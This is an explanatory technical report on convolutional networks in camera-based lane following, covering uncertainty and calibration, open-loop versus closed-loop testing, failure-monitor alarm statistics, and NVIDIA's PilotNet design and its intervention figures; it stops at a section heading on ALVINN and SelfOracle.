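# Convolutional networks in autonomous lane following: how their confidence is measured and where it fails

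## Lane following by camera, and what a network's confidence means

Lane following is the task of keeping a vehicle within its lane by steering. *Two is Better Than One* (Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues, 2023) also calls it "lane keeping" or "lane centring", and uses "lane keeping" for everything from a warning when the car crosses a line to software that steers with no driver. The task is older than the networks that now perform it. *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Autonomous Driving* (Grigorescu, Trasnea and colleagues, 2019) reports that in 1994 a car called VaMP drove 1,600 km, 95% of it autonomously.

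Many current lane-following systems pass camera images through a convolutional network, a neural network whose early layers apply the same small filters at every position in an image. The network produces an output in the same format for every image, even for a snow-covered road when all its training images showed dry roads in sunshine. Engineers have therefore tried to add a second number that rises when the output is likely to be wrong.

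### Two designs

In the end-to-end design, one network turns the camera image directly into a steering command or a path. In the other design, a network does only lane detection (locating the lane lines or the lane centre), and a separate controller steers. The controller can be very simple. One that Biagiola and colleagues use adds the car's distance from the lane centre, the change in that distance since the last step, and the running total of that distance, each multiplied by a fixed constant.

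*DeepLanes* describes a lane detector that Gurghian, Koduri and colleagues built at Ford. Two cameras on the sides of the car look down at the road, and for each image the network picks the pixel row where the lane marking begins, out of 316 candidates, or a 317th option meaning that no marking is visible. The paper calls the network "end-to-end" because it goes directly from image to lane position, but this report counts it as a detector because it doesn't output steering. An engineer can spot a detection error by drawing the detected line over the image, whereas a steering angle is harder to check by eye. But a controller that receives only a lane position will still steer by it when it is wrong.

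### What a convolutional layer computes, and how driving data trains it

Take one row of six pixels across a lane line, with brightness 2 for asphalt and 9 for paint:

2, 2, 9, 2, 2, 2

and a filter of three weights: −1, 2, −1. The layer places the filter over the first three pixels, multiplies each weight by the pixel under it and adds the results: −2 + 4 − 9 = −7. One pixel further along it gets −2 + 18 − 2 = 14. The last two positions give −7 and 0. The layer then adds a constant called the bias (zero here) and applies an activation function, most often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. What remains is 0, 14, 0, 0, a single spike where the filter sits centred on the paint. If the paint moves one pixel to the right, the spike moves one place to the right, with no change to the weights.

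Grigorescu and colleagues write the whole step as M′ = φ(M ∗ w + b), where M is the image or the previous layer's output, w the filter, b the bias, φ the activation function and ∗ the sliding multiply-and-add. Real filters cover a square of pixels in all three colours. The first layer of DeepLanes has 32 filters, each 18 by 18 pixels. Training sets the filters' weights, and Gurghian and colleagues found that many of their trained first-layer filters responded to dark-bright-dark transitions, much like the toy filter above.

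Steering networks usually learn by imitating recorded human drivers. A camera films the road, and each frame is labeled with the driver's steering angle at that moment. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the squared difference between its angle and the driver's. One widely used dataset, from a self-driving challenge by the online school Udacity, has 33,808 training images at 20 frames per second, or about 28 minutes of driving. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, found only sunny weather in the dataset's test recordings.

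Competent drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so recorded driving contains few views from anywhere else. Gurghian and colleagues found that markings near the edges of the picture were rare in their 80,000 real images, so they made 40,000 semi-artificial images to supply more of them.

### Outputs that look like confidence

Suppose the recordings include a place where the road splits around a traffic island, and drivers steered 10° left half the time and 10° right the other half. An output of 10° right is correct on half of these frames and 20° off on the rest, for an average squared error of 200. An output of 0° is always 10° off, for an average of 100. Training on squared error therefore favours 0°, which steers the car straight at the island. The same network also outputs 0° on an empty straight road, and the controller cannot distinguish the two cases from that number alone. Kendall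 and Gal (2017) note more generally, in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, that ordinary deep learning does not represent uncertainty when the output is a plain quantity.

A classifier's output looks like a probability, but it may not match the classifier's real chance of being right. DeepLanes produces a raw score for each of its 317 options and applies the softmax function, which replaces each score z with exp(z) divided by the sum of all the exponentials. The results are positive and add up to one. With three options and scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling every score, to 4, 2 and 0, raises the top probability to 0.87 but leaves the winning option the same, so the network is still right and wrong on exactly the same images. At most one of those two top probabilities can be the real chance of being right, and the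 softmax formula can't show which, if either, is correct.

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) explain how training can push the scores up in this way. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by raising its probabilities. They compared a 5-layer network with a 110-layer one on a standard set of photographs in 100 classes. The small network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The large one was more accurate, but its confidence was substantially higher than its accuracy.

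The sum-to-one rule also causes a problem when an image is unlike anything in the training data. DeepLanes has an option for "no marking visible" but none for an unfamiliar image, so it must still divide the full probability among its 317 options.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Kendall and Gal distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the scene or the sensor. If a lane line is so blurred that its edge could be anywhere in a 20 cm band, another thousand pictures of equally blurred lines will not narrow the band. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. If a network was trained only on sunny roads, its training data does not show how to steer on a snowy one, and adding snowy footage would reduce the uncertainty.

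A steering network can learn to report the aleatoric part. Kendall and Gal give it a second output, a variance σ², and train both outputs on the loss

(y − ŷ)² / 2σ² + ½ log σ²

where y is the driver's angle and ŷ the network's. Say the network is 4° off. If it reports σ = 1, the loss is 8. If it reports σ = 20, the first term almost vanishes but the second brings the loss to about 3.0. The lowest loss, about 1.9, comes at σ = 4, the true size of the error. So the network learns to report large variances on the sort of image where it tends to be far off, without anybody labelling images as difficult.

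This does not help on the snowy road, because the variance output was trained on the same sunny frames as the steering output, and on snow both are guesses. Kendall and Gal therefore warn that aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify inputs from outside the training data. Epistemic uncertainty has to be estimated separately, usually from how much the answer would differ between several networks that fit the training data about equally well.

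The textbook definition of epistemic uncertainty, in Kendall and Gal's words, is uncertainty "which can be explained away given enough data", but whether more data helps depends on which data are added. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case with two regions, where all the training data come from region 0 and a hidden coin flip decides the correct answer in region 1. The labels in region 0 carry no information about the coin, so a million more of them leave the uncertainty about region 1 unchanged, while one observation from region 1 removes it. Similarly, more sunny footage may never reduce a lane-following network's uncertainty about snow. Young also shows that even if a small fraction η of the frames is snowy, the dataset needs at least on the order of 1/η frames before collecting more starts to help.

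*JUCAL* (2026) points out that measuring something additional can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, although its definition suggests it is fixed. For example, a second camera with a cleaner lens might well find the blurred line. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the division between the two types contains contradictions. For lane following, the two terms are probably still worth keeping as a rough guide to the remedy, which is to record different roads when the uncertainty is epistemic and to fit a better sensor when it is aleatoric.

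### Calibration and distribution shift

A network is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Guo and colleagues give the standard example that, of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. Similarly, if a steering network reports a variance, its 90% intervals should contain the driver's steering angle 90% of the time.

Calibration is an average over a collection of images, so it holds only for conditions like those in the collection. Distribution shift, a difference between the conditions met in use and those in the training data, tends to make networks overconfident, which is the more dangerous error. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested six families of image classifier on ordinary photographs and on versions with blur, noise, weather effects and other damage. The older families were overconfident on damaged images,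 and more so as the damage grew. Three newer families were underconfident on clean images. Damage raised their confidence relative to their accuracy, which cancelled part of the original error, so their calibration improved more by luck than through robustness.

In the same experiments, rescaling the scores after training, so that confidence matches accuracy on familiar images, cut the average gap for one newer network from 0.094 to 0.016. For another, every rescaling method tested left the network worse calibrated on the two most severe levels of damage than no rescaling at all. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) had also found that, after rescaling, calibration error rose under shift for every model it examined. All of these networks classify photographs rather than steer, but the same difficulty applies to lane following, because an engineer can only rescale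 against images that somebody has already collected.

### Recorded frames and closed-loop tests

The easiest way to test a steering network is to run it on recorded frames and compare its angles with the driver's. This is an open-loop test, since the network's output has no effect on the next image. In a closed-loop test, the network steers a real or simulated car, so its steering determines the next image. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes this as a difference in distributions, because an open-loop test scores a network on the situations an expert driver got into, while a closed-loop test uses the situations that result from the network's own steering.

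Ul Haq and colleagues measured how far open-loop and closed-loop tests can disagree. They ran each of three networks from the Udacity challenge through 90 scenarios in a commercial driving simulator, once under each test. A network passed the open-loop test if its average error was below 2.5°, and the closed-loop test if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane centre.

| Network | Passed open-loop | Of these, failed closed-loop |
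|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 53 of 90 | 40 |
| Chauffeur | 75 of 90 | 57 |
| Komanda | 66 of 90 | 53 |

The reverse happened in two of 270 runs, where the network failed on recorded frames but then drove acceptably. Both cases were close to the thresholds, on roads too short for the drift to build up. The scenarios included rain, fog and snow, so the failure rates are weak evidence of how these networks drive on a clear day. The comparison between the tests is more reliable, because both used the same scenarios.

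In one run, the error on every frame stayed below 1°, but the car still ended up more than 1.5 m from the lane centre. A car that points steadily 1° off course drifts roughly 1.5 m to the side over 86 m, which takes about ten seconds at 30 km/h. An average of absolute errors also ignores their direction, so alternating errors of +1° and −1° get the same open-loop score as a constant error of +1°, even though the alternating errors largely cancel on the road.

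The drift then compounds. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2019) describes how, when the network orders a turn by some angle, the camera's field of view swings by that angle a moment later, which changes the next image. A small error thus produces a slightly off-centre view, which careful drivers rarely record. The network's next answer is likely to be somewhat worse, and the view after that even less familiar. The network has caused this distribution shift itself, on a road that may be ordinary. Recorded frames cannot show whether it would recover, a limitation that *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) also stresses.

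Newer open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving better. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results for systems that plan a car's whole path through traffic. Across seven systems, the distance between planned and recorded paths had no significant correlation with closed-loop driving quality. A score that checks for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving quality across eight systems, although the system ranked third by this score ranked fifth in closed-loop driving. Both samples are small, and planning a path through traffic is a broader task than lane following.

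### Counting alarms

A runtime monitor is a component that checks a system in use and warns when its output may be wrong. Calibration alone is not enough, because a useful monitor has to give failures different scores from the other frames. If a steering network fails on 20 frames in 1,000, a monitor that reports "98% confident" on every frame is perfectly calibrated but never warns of a failure.

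Suppose a monitor watches those 1,000 frames and produces these (invented) results:

| | Network fails | Network succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| No alarm | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The detection rate, or recall, is the share of failures that set off an alarm (16/20, or 80%). The false-alarm rate is the share of successes that set one off (49/980, or 5%). Precision is the share of alarms that are correct (16/65, or about 25%), so about three alarms in four are false even though the detection rate is fairly high and the false-alarm rate is low.

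These figures depend on a threshold. Most monitors score each frame and raise an alarm when the score passes the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but also causes more false alarms. To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold and take the area under the curve, the AUROC. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If two failures score 0.9 and 0.4 and three successes score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the failure scores higher in five of the six failure-success pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

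AUROC takes no account of how common failures are, and on the road that matters enormously. If p is the share of frames that fail, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

If the same monitor, with d still at 80% and f at 5%, watches a network that fails on one frame in 10,000 instead of one in 50, a million frames contain 100 failures. The monitor catches 80 of them and raises 49,995 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 626 is real, even though its AUROC is unchanged. At 20 frames per second, a 5% false-alarm rate produces an average of one false alarm per second. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.008%.

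Counting false alarms by frame somewhat exaggerates the nuisance, since neighbouring frames look alike and false alarms tend to come in runs that a driver would experience as one long warning. A monitor can also wait for several high scores in a row before it sounds. This removes isolated false alarms but delays real warnings, and the car may already be drifting during the delay.

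## NVIDIA's PilotNet: what convolution gives a steering network and what it does not

PilotNet is a convolutional network that steers a car using images from a single front-facing camera. A group at the chip maker NVIDIA built the first version, called DAVE-2, in 2015 and 2016. Engineers commonly justify using convolution in such a network by saying that it resists overfitting and is translation-invariant, meaning that its output stays the same when the picture shifts. PilotNet is a useful case for testing both claims because NVIDIA has described its structure, training and road tests in some detail. Convolution does help the network resist overfitting, but only on roads like those in the training data. No network that keeps a car in its lane can be literally translation-invariant, because its steering must change when the lane shifts in the picture.

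### The 2016 system

*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes a recording car with three cameras behind the windshield, at the left, centre and right. While a person drove, the car stored the video together with the driver's steering command. By 28 March 2016 the group had about 72 hours of driving, mostly from central New Jersey, by day and night and in sun, rain, fog and snow.

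The network outputs 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. A bend with a radius of 100 m gives 0.01, one of 1,000 m gives 0.001, and a straight road gives 0. Left turns have negative values. The network uses 1/r because it passes smoothly through zero between left and right turns, whereas r grows to infinity as the road straightens and then jumps to the opposite sign.

For lane following, the group kept only the frames in which the driver was staying in a lane and sampled them at 10 per second. At that rate, 72 hours would give about 2.6 million frames, so the training set was somewhat smaller because the group had discarded the rest. The group also raised the share of curves so that the network would not learn to favour driving straight.

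Like other recordings of careful driving, these had few off-centre views. The two side cameras supplied some, and the group made the rest by distorting images to look as if the car had moved sideways or turned, a method already used to train ALVINN, an earlier road-following network. The distortion assumes flat ground, so if a camera at height h moves sideways by d, a point on the road that appears y pixels below the horizon moves by y × d/h pixels. For a camera 1.5 m above the road and a shift of 0.5 m, a point 30 pixels below the horizon moves 10 pixels, and a point on the horizon doesn't move. The group gave each altered image a new steering label that would return the car to its proper position and heading within two seconds.

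### Counting the weights

The network's input is an image 66 pixels high and 200 wide, with three colour channels. A fixed step rescales the pixel values, and the image then passes through five convolutional layers and three fully connected layers. In the fully connected layers, every unit has its own weight for every input. The first three convolutional layers use a stride of 2, meaning that the filter moves two pixels at a time, so each layer roughly halves the width and height. The paper's diagram gives the layer sizes, and the rest of this table is calculated from them.

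| Layer | Filter, stride | Output (rows × columns × channels) | Parameters | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 5×5, 2 | 31 × 98 × 24 | 1,824 | 5,468,400 |
| Convolution 2 | 5×5, 2 | 14 × 47 × 36 | 21,636 | 14,212,800 |
| Convolution 3 | 5×5, 2 | 5 × 22 × 48 | 43,248 | 4,752,000 |
| Convolution 4 | 3×3, 1 | 3 × 20 × 64 | 27,712 | 1,658,880 |
| Convolution 5 | 3×3, 1 | 1 × 18 × 64 | 36,928 | 663,552 |
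| Fully connected 1 | | 100 | 115,300 | 115,200 |
| Fully connected 2 | | 50 | 5,050 | 5,000 |
| Fully connected 3 | | 10 | 510 | 500 |
| Output | | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| Total | | | 252,219 | 26,876,342 |

Both totals agree with the figures Bojarski and colleagues give, about 250,000 parameters and 27 million connections.

Each filter in PilotNet's first layer covers 5 × 5 pixels in three colours, so it has 75 weights. The layer's 24 filters have 1,800 weights in total, plus 24 biases. A fully connected layer with the same output would need about 2.9 billion weights, because it would link each of 39,600 input values to each of 72,912 output values. Convolution reduces this number in two ways, although most people credit only weight sharing. Connecting each output to a small patch of the input reduces the 2.9 billion to 5.5 million, a factor of 528. Sharing the same weights across all 3,038 positions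 then reduces the 5.5 million to 1,800.

The comparison with a layer of 2.9 billion weights slightly overstates the advantage of convolution, because a practical fully connected network would have fewer units. Almost half of PilotNet's own parameters, about 121,000, are in the fully connected layers and the output, which do not share weights. *DeepPicar* (2017), which describes a copy of PilotNet on a toy-sized car, mentions an open-source version with one additional fully connected layer. That layer added about 1.3 million parameters, five times as many as in the whole original network.

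The number of parameters is also a poor guide to how much computation a network of this kind needs. *An End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Autonomous Driving* compares the computational demand of a smaller steering network with that of PilotNet by counting trainable parameters. In PilotNet, the fully connected layers hold 48% of the parameters but less than half a percent of the connections, and the number of connections determines how many multiplications each frame takes.

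### What weight sharing does about overfitting

A network overfits when it learns details peculiar to its training images, such as a particular tree beside one bend, and then does worse on new images from the same kind of road. Weight sharing reduces this risk by making each filter learn from many places at once. A first-layer filter in PilotNet applies the same 75 weights at 3,038 positions in every image. If it learns to respond to the edge of a painted line on the left of the image, it also responds to the same edge on the right. A fully connected unit would have to learn the right-hand edge separately, from images that show one there.

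Only the convolutional layers have this advantage. The first fully connected layer has a separate weight for each of the 1,152 values in the last feature map, so it can learn how to steer for a line near the edge of the picture only from training images with a line there. PilotNet therefore still needed its distorted images, just as Gurghian and colleagues needed semi-artificial ones for their lane detector.

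A network with few parameters can still memorise its training data. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, cite an earlier experiment in which a simple network reached zero training loss on noisy labels. Since noise contains no rule to learn, the network must have stored the labels.

There is some evidence from driving that convolution helps. Teti, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *A Systematic Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures in an Autonomous Vehicle*, trained seven networks on about 250,000 frames from people driving a small remote-controlled vehicle around an indoor foam track, then had each network drive the track. Every network except the fully connected one reached a success rate of around 80% with at least one type of image. The fully connected network had just 64 units in each hidden layer, but its first layer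 still needed about 8 million weights for colour images. The seven networks also differed in depth, width and much else, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap came from weight sharing.

The same experiment shows that a good result under familiar conditions guarantees little elsewhere. AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, performed best overall. It succeeded on 100% of its runs when conditions matched the training data, but its success rate fell to 55% when the researchers changed the track and its surroundings and put unfamiliar objects on the course.

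PilotNet had a similar failure shortly before a public demonstration in Las Vegas in January 2017. Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, report that the group had set up the course during unusual rain and trained the network on recordings made there. The car drove worse when the sun came out, and it failed to stay in its lanes when the organisers changed the fences and banners around the course. The group recorded new data on site and retrained the network, and the car then drove well throughout the show.

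Weight sharing could not have prevented this. It builds in only the assumption that a filter useful at one position in the picture is useful at the others, which does not relate wet asphalt to dry asphalt or an old fence to a new one. The network learns the shared weights from the training frames, and if those frames are all rainy, a filter can come to depend on the look of rain at every position.

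### Why a steering network must respond to a shift

The second reason for convolution, translation invariance, runs together two properties. A layer is *equivariant* to shifts if shifting its input shifts its output by the same amount. It is *invariant* if shifting its input leaves its output unchanged. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, writes the two conditions as

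shift(F(X)) = F(shift(X)) and F(X) = F(shift(X))

where X is the image and F the network or layer.

The three-weight filter in the earlier example is equivariant, since moving the paint one pixel to the right shifts its output from 0, 14, 0, 0 to 0, 0, 14, 0. If the next step keeps only the largest value, the result is 14 in both cases. This result is invariant, so it shows that there is paint in the row but not where.

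Losing position usually doesn't matter to an image classifier, since a dog is a dog on either side of the picture, but it does matter to a lane follower. When a car turns slightly away from the direction of the lane, the whole scene slides sideways across the camera image. In early versions of PilotNet that took images 209 pixels wide, one degree of view covered about 3.9 pixels, so a network whose output stayed the same under a 4-pixel shift would give the same command to a car pointing straight down the lane and to one pointing 1° towards its edge. The closed-loop tests showed that a steady error of that size can carry a car well away from the lane centre. An invariant network also couldn't give the controller the car's distance from the lane centre, since that distance shows up in the image mainly as the position of the lines.

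PilotNet's last stages let its steering depend on where a feature appears in the image. The final feature map is one row high and 18 columns wide, with 64 channels. The fully connected layer has different weights for each column, so the same feature can push the steering left when it appears in one column and right in another.

Training then makes the network use this freedom. In an early outdoor test with a wheeled robot called Husky, the network drove a few tens of metres along a path before drifting off. The group suspected that it had learned to recover from sideways displacement but not from pointing in the wrong direction. They added images in which they moved every pixel left or right by the same amount, each with a corrected steering command, and the robot then stayed on the path. The added images taught the network to respond to sideways shifts, to which convolution supposedly makes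 a network indifferent.

Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning*, shifted 200 road images sideways by various amounts and found that the median change in PilotNet's output was linear in the shift. They also used the network's feature maps to find the parts of each image that most influenced steering, mostly lane lines, road edges and the lower parts of parked cars. Shifting only those parts changed the output nearly as much as shifting the whole image, and shifting only the background changed it much less. So PilotNet responds weakly to the background's position, a sort of invariance that a driver would want, but it learned this from the data. The background result is perhaps less impressive than it sounds, because the group had widened the influential regions by 30 pixels. If those were pixels of the 66-row input,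 the regions would have covered much of the road scene.

In another lane-following experiment, Teti and colleagues added a 30-pixel border to their images and cropped them at random, and they don't mention changing the label, which was the driver's action. Cropping without changing the label teaches a network to ignore small shifts rather than correct for them. This probably did limited harm on their track, because the network chose among only four actions (pivot left, pivot right, forward and backward) and a small shift often leaves the right choice unchanged. It would matter more for an output like 1/r, where almost every shift changes the right answer.

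### Strides and borders

Even the equivariance of a convolutional network is only approximate, mainly because of the stride. The filter's two outputs in the earlier example were 0, 14, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 14, 0. A stride of 2 keeps only the first and third values, so the first row becomes 0, 0 and the second becomes 0, 14. Moving the paint by one pixel therefore changes the filter's response from zero to full strength.

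Zhang gives a similar example for max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small group. Pooling the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 in pairs gives 0, 1, 0, 1. After a shift of one pixel, it gives 1, 1, 1, 1. He also shows that, apart from effects at the borders, exact equivariance holds only for shifts that are multiples of the combined stride. PilotNet has three layers with a stride of 2, so its combined stride is 8, and only one horizontal shift in eight moves the final features without otherwise changing them. If the 2016 images, 200 pixels wide, also had roughly 3.9 pixels per degree, 8 pixels correspond to about 2° of heading, which is more than most corrections a car needs on a straight road.

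The standard remedy in signal engineering is to blur before discarding values. Blurring the two toy rows with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ and then keeping the first and third values gives 3.5, 3.5 for the first paint position and 0, 7 for the second. Averaging the positions 1 and 3, weighted by these values, gives 2 and 3, which are the original positions of the spike. A fully connected layer can do that kind of sum, so in this example blurring preserves what the steering output needs. Zhang added blurring to several image classifiers. For ResNet50, a widely used one, the share of images that got the same label under two different shifts rose by up to 2.1 percentage points, and accuracy rose by 0.7 to 0.9 points.

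Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, shrank each picture, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel. A classifier's top answer changed in up to 30% of cases. This figure is often quoted, but the setup is artificial. When they shifted an ordinary crop by one pixel instead, ResNet50 changed its answer for 14% of images in one public version and 6% in another. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, later got about 5.5% for ResNet50 with realistic shifts, in which one column of pixels leaves the picture and a new one enters.

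Training on shifted images does not fully fix this. Azulay and Weiss found that networks learned to ignore shifts only for images very similar to those in the training set. That limit probably applies to PilotNet too, although it was trained to respond to shifts with the correct steering, not to ignore them. On an unfamiliar road, it might well respond to a 4-pixel shift with the wrong correction.

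Some designs offer a stronger guarantee of shift invariance. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) achieves perfect invariance in tests where pixels pushed off one edge of the picture reappear at the opposite edge, which doesn't happen when a camera turns. Shifman and Weiss tested a later network with the same kind of guarantee and found that, for 11% of images, some realistic one-pixel shift could still change its result. Even if the guarantee held, it would be of little use for lane following, because steering requires features that move smoothly with the image and an output that changes with them.

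These experiments all used photo classifiers, and a switch from one label to another is a cruder change than a small error in 1/r. The 2017 shift experiment doesn't show how smoothly PilotNet responds, because the median over 200 images can rise in a straight line even if the output for each image jumps about. The NVIDIA group noticed that the predicted path sometimes jiggled from one frame to the next. They traced this to mislabelled training data, and the car's inertia smoothed out much of the effect.

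Borders have the reverse effect, because they give a convolutional network information about position. Many networks pad the image with zeros around its edges so that each layer's output is the same size as its input. On a featureless stretch of road with brightness 2 everywhere, the filter −1, 2, −1 gives −2 + 4 − 2 = 0 in the middle. At the left end, where one of the three pixels is a padded zero, it gives 0 + 4 − 2 = 2. Later layers can pass this nonzero output inward from the border.

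Islam and colleagues tested how much information about position such networks carry. They froze the weights of image classifiers and trained only a small extra layer to produce the same map for every picture, one that brightens steadily across the frame. On photographs, the correlation between the layer's output and the true map was 0.742 when the layer received the features of a network called VGG16, and 0.012 when it received the raw image. With VGG16's features, a plain white image gave 0.873, although position could be inferred only from its border. When the researchers removed the padding from VGG16, the correlation on photographs fell to 0.381. That is still well above zero, but the number is hard to interpret because removing the padding from a network trained with it disturbs all of its features. A larger follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues,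 2021), concluded that networks without padding do not encode position.

Border effects can reveal position even in networks whose design seems translation-invariant. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) describes a network that could perfectly classify a patch's location in the image, although it had only one convolutional layer followed by a step that keeps the largest value in the whole map. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) finds that position can also survive averaging over the whole map, because different channels come to represent different places. A lane follower that ends in such a step could therefore retain the car's position in the lane, but it would depend on a side effect of the borders to do so. The 2016 PilotNet had no padding, as its layer sizes show, and got position from its fully connected layers alone. The 2020 version uses padding with its 3×3 filters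 and also has fully connected layers.

### Convolution beside transformers

Transformers have replaced convolutional networks in much of computer vision. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and computes each patch's new features as a weighted mixture of all the patches, with weights that depend on what the patches contain. A convolutional filter has fixed weights and covers only its neighbourhood. The transformer's mixing step does not use the order of the patches, so designers usually add an explicit code for each patch's position.

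This design still uses convolution. Its first step multiplies every patch by the same weights, which for patches 16 pixels wide is exactly a convolution with 16 × 16 filters and a stride of 16. It therefore has the same weakness as other strided layers. Shifman and Weiss tested several models, including DINOv2, a large transformer trained on a huge collection of images. Its label changed in only about 2.4% of random one-pixel shifts, fewer than for ResNet50. But for nearly 40% of images, some one-pixel shift changed its internal features enough that a different photograph became the closest match. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) reports a transformer, also for classifying photographs, that withstands realistic shifts better than several others, including CvT, which builds convolutions into a transformer.

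Researchers still use the 2016 PilotNet design as a reference for lane following in small vehicles. *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026) describes a miniature car with two onboard microcontrollers and a separate computer that runs the network. It calls DeepPicar, which copied PilotNet onto a $70 Raspberry Pi vehicle, the reference study for running convolutional networks in real time on cheap hardware. PilotNet suits such machines because it has only 250,000 parameters. Its use in small vehicles is weak evidence about production cars, whose makers have far more computing power and may combine convolutional and transformer layers in the same network.

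NVIDIA's later versions of PilotNet kept convolution but relied less on it to keep the number of weights small. By 2020 PilotNet used a modified ResNet, a deeper convolutional design, followed by fully connected layers. The first fully connected layer connects 10,240 inputs to 256 units, which takes 2.6 million weights, about ten times as many as the entire 2016 network. By then the group was training on millions of frames.

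### What 98% and ten miles measure

The group tested each network in simulation before it drove a real car. The simulator took recorded video and distorted each frame to show what the camera would have seen if the network had been steering. When the simulated car strayed more than one metre from the lane centre, the program counted an intervention and put the car back in the middle. Assuming that a real intervention would take six seconds, Bojarski and colleagues defined

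autonomy = (1 − 6N/T) × 100%

where N is the number of interventions and T the length of the test in seconds. Ten interventions in 600 seconds give 90%.

The formula makes frequent failures look rare. A score of 98% means that 6N/T is 0.02, which works out to one intervention every 300 seconds. Over the group's simulated test routes, about three hours and 100 miles of driving, that would be 36 interventions, or one every 2.8 miles. A score of 99.9% would still mean one every 100 minutes.

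The paper's best-known result is that the car was autonomous for about 98% of a typical drive from Holmdel to Atlantic Highlands in New Jersey. This was measured on the road, with autonomy defined differently, as the share of time in which the car steered itself, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. In a 20-minute drive, the other 2% is 24 seconds, which could be one long takeover or four of six seconds each. The percentage is the same in either case, and it doesn't measure how close the car came to leaving its lane.

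The group also drove ten miles on the Garden State Parkway, a divided highway, without an intervention. If interventions occur independently at a constant rate of λ per mile, the chance of none in n miles is e^(−λn). For ten miles, this chance is 5% when λ is about 0.3, or one intervention every 3.3 miles on average. The drive therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.3 per mile.

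The group's later figures suggest that the true rate was not far below this bound. In 2020 Bojarski and colleagues reported that early PilotNet had averaged about 10 km between interventions in the centre lane of the same parkway. At that rate, the probability of driving ten miles (16 km) without an intervention is e^(−1.6), or about 20%.

By 2020 the average on highways, excluding places where they split or merge, had reached about 500 km without maps, radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). A round trip of about 1,300 km from New Jersey to North Carolina, with some heavy rain and night driving, needed one intervention on the highway. The same kind of calculation for this trip gives, with 95% confidence, an average of at least about 270 km, which is consistent with 500 km but can't confirm it. The group's chart of the average over the years comes from simulation,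 where a failure means a wheel touching the lane boundary, so the 500 km may also come largely from simulated driving. NVIDIA's *Researching and Developing an Autonomous Vehicle Lane-Following System* recommends PilotNet as one component of a larger system with additional sensors and maps.

The simulator's results were misleading in mid-2019, when the simulated distance between failures kept rising while the real car became less steady. The first hint was that networks trained only to stay in lane changed lanes perfectly in simulation wherever the recorded human driver had done so. The cause was the flat-ground distortion, which bends anything that stands up from the road, such as a lamppost, by an amount that depends on how far the simulated car is from the recorded path. The training images contained the same distortion, so the networks had learned to steer in whatever direction reduced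 it, but it is absent on a real road.

To measure the problem, the group recorded one highway route twice, first keeping to the left of the lane and then to the right. A sound network should drive in the same place in simulations of both recordings. If the human drove one metre to either side of centre and the network drove half a metre to the same side each time, the score is 50%. Networks trained on the drivers' own paths often scored above 50%. The group then replaced those paths with lane centres marked by human labellers. Because drivers wander by about 20 cm, the distortions no longer reliably indicated the correct answer, and scores fell below 5%. The networks were convolutional both before and after this change. The 2020 paper accordingly ranks diagnostic tools above network architecture among its lessons.

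### An image with no road

Like any single steering value, PilotNet's output does not indicate whether an image is unfamiliar, so a warning would have to come from another source.

In 2016 Bojarski and colleagues examined the network's feature maps for two images, one of an unpaved road and one of a forest with no road. For the unpaved road, the maps from the first two convolutional layers clearly showed the road's outline, although the network had never been given labelled outlines. For the forest, the maps contained mostly noise. The network would still have produced a steering command for the forest, since its later layers compute one from any input they receive.

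The pair of images suggests that a network's internal features might help show when its output is worthless. But the system's developers judged this by eye, from one image of each kind. They did not turn the noise into a score, choose a threshold or count how often an ordinary road produces equally noisy maps. A forest is also an easy case. On the Las Vegas course, the lanes were still in view when the fences changed, so the feature maps may have looked orderly while the car was leaving its lane.

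## ALVINN and SelfOracle: judging an unfamiliar road by how well its image can be reconstructed

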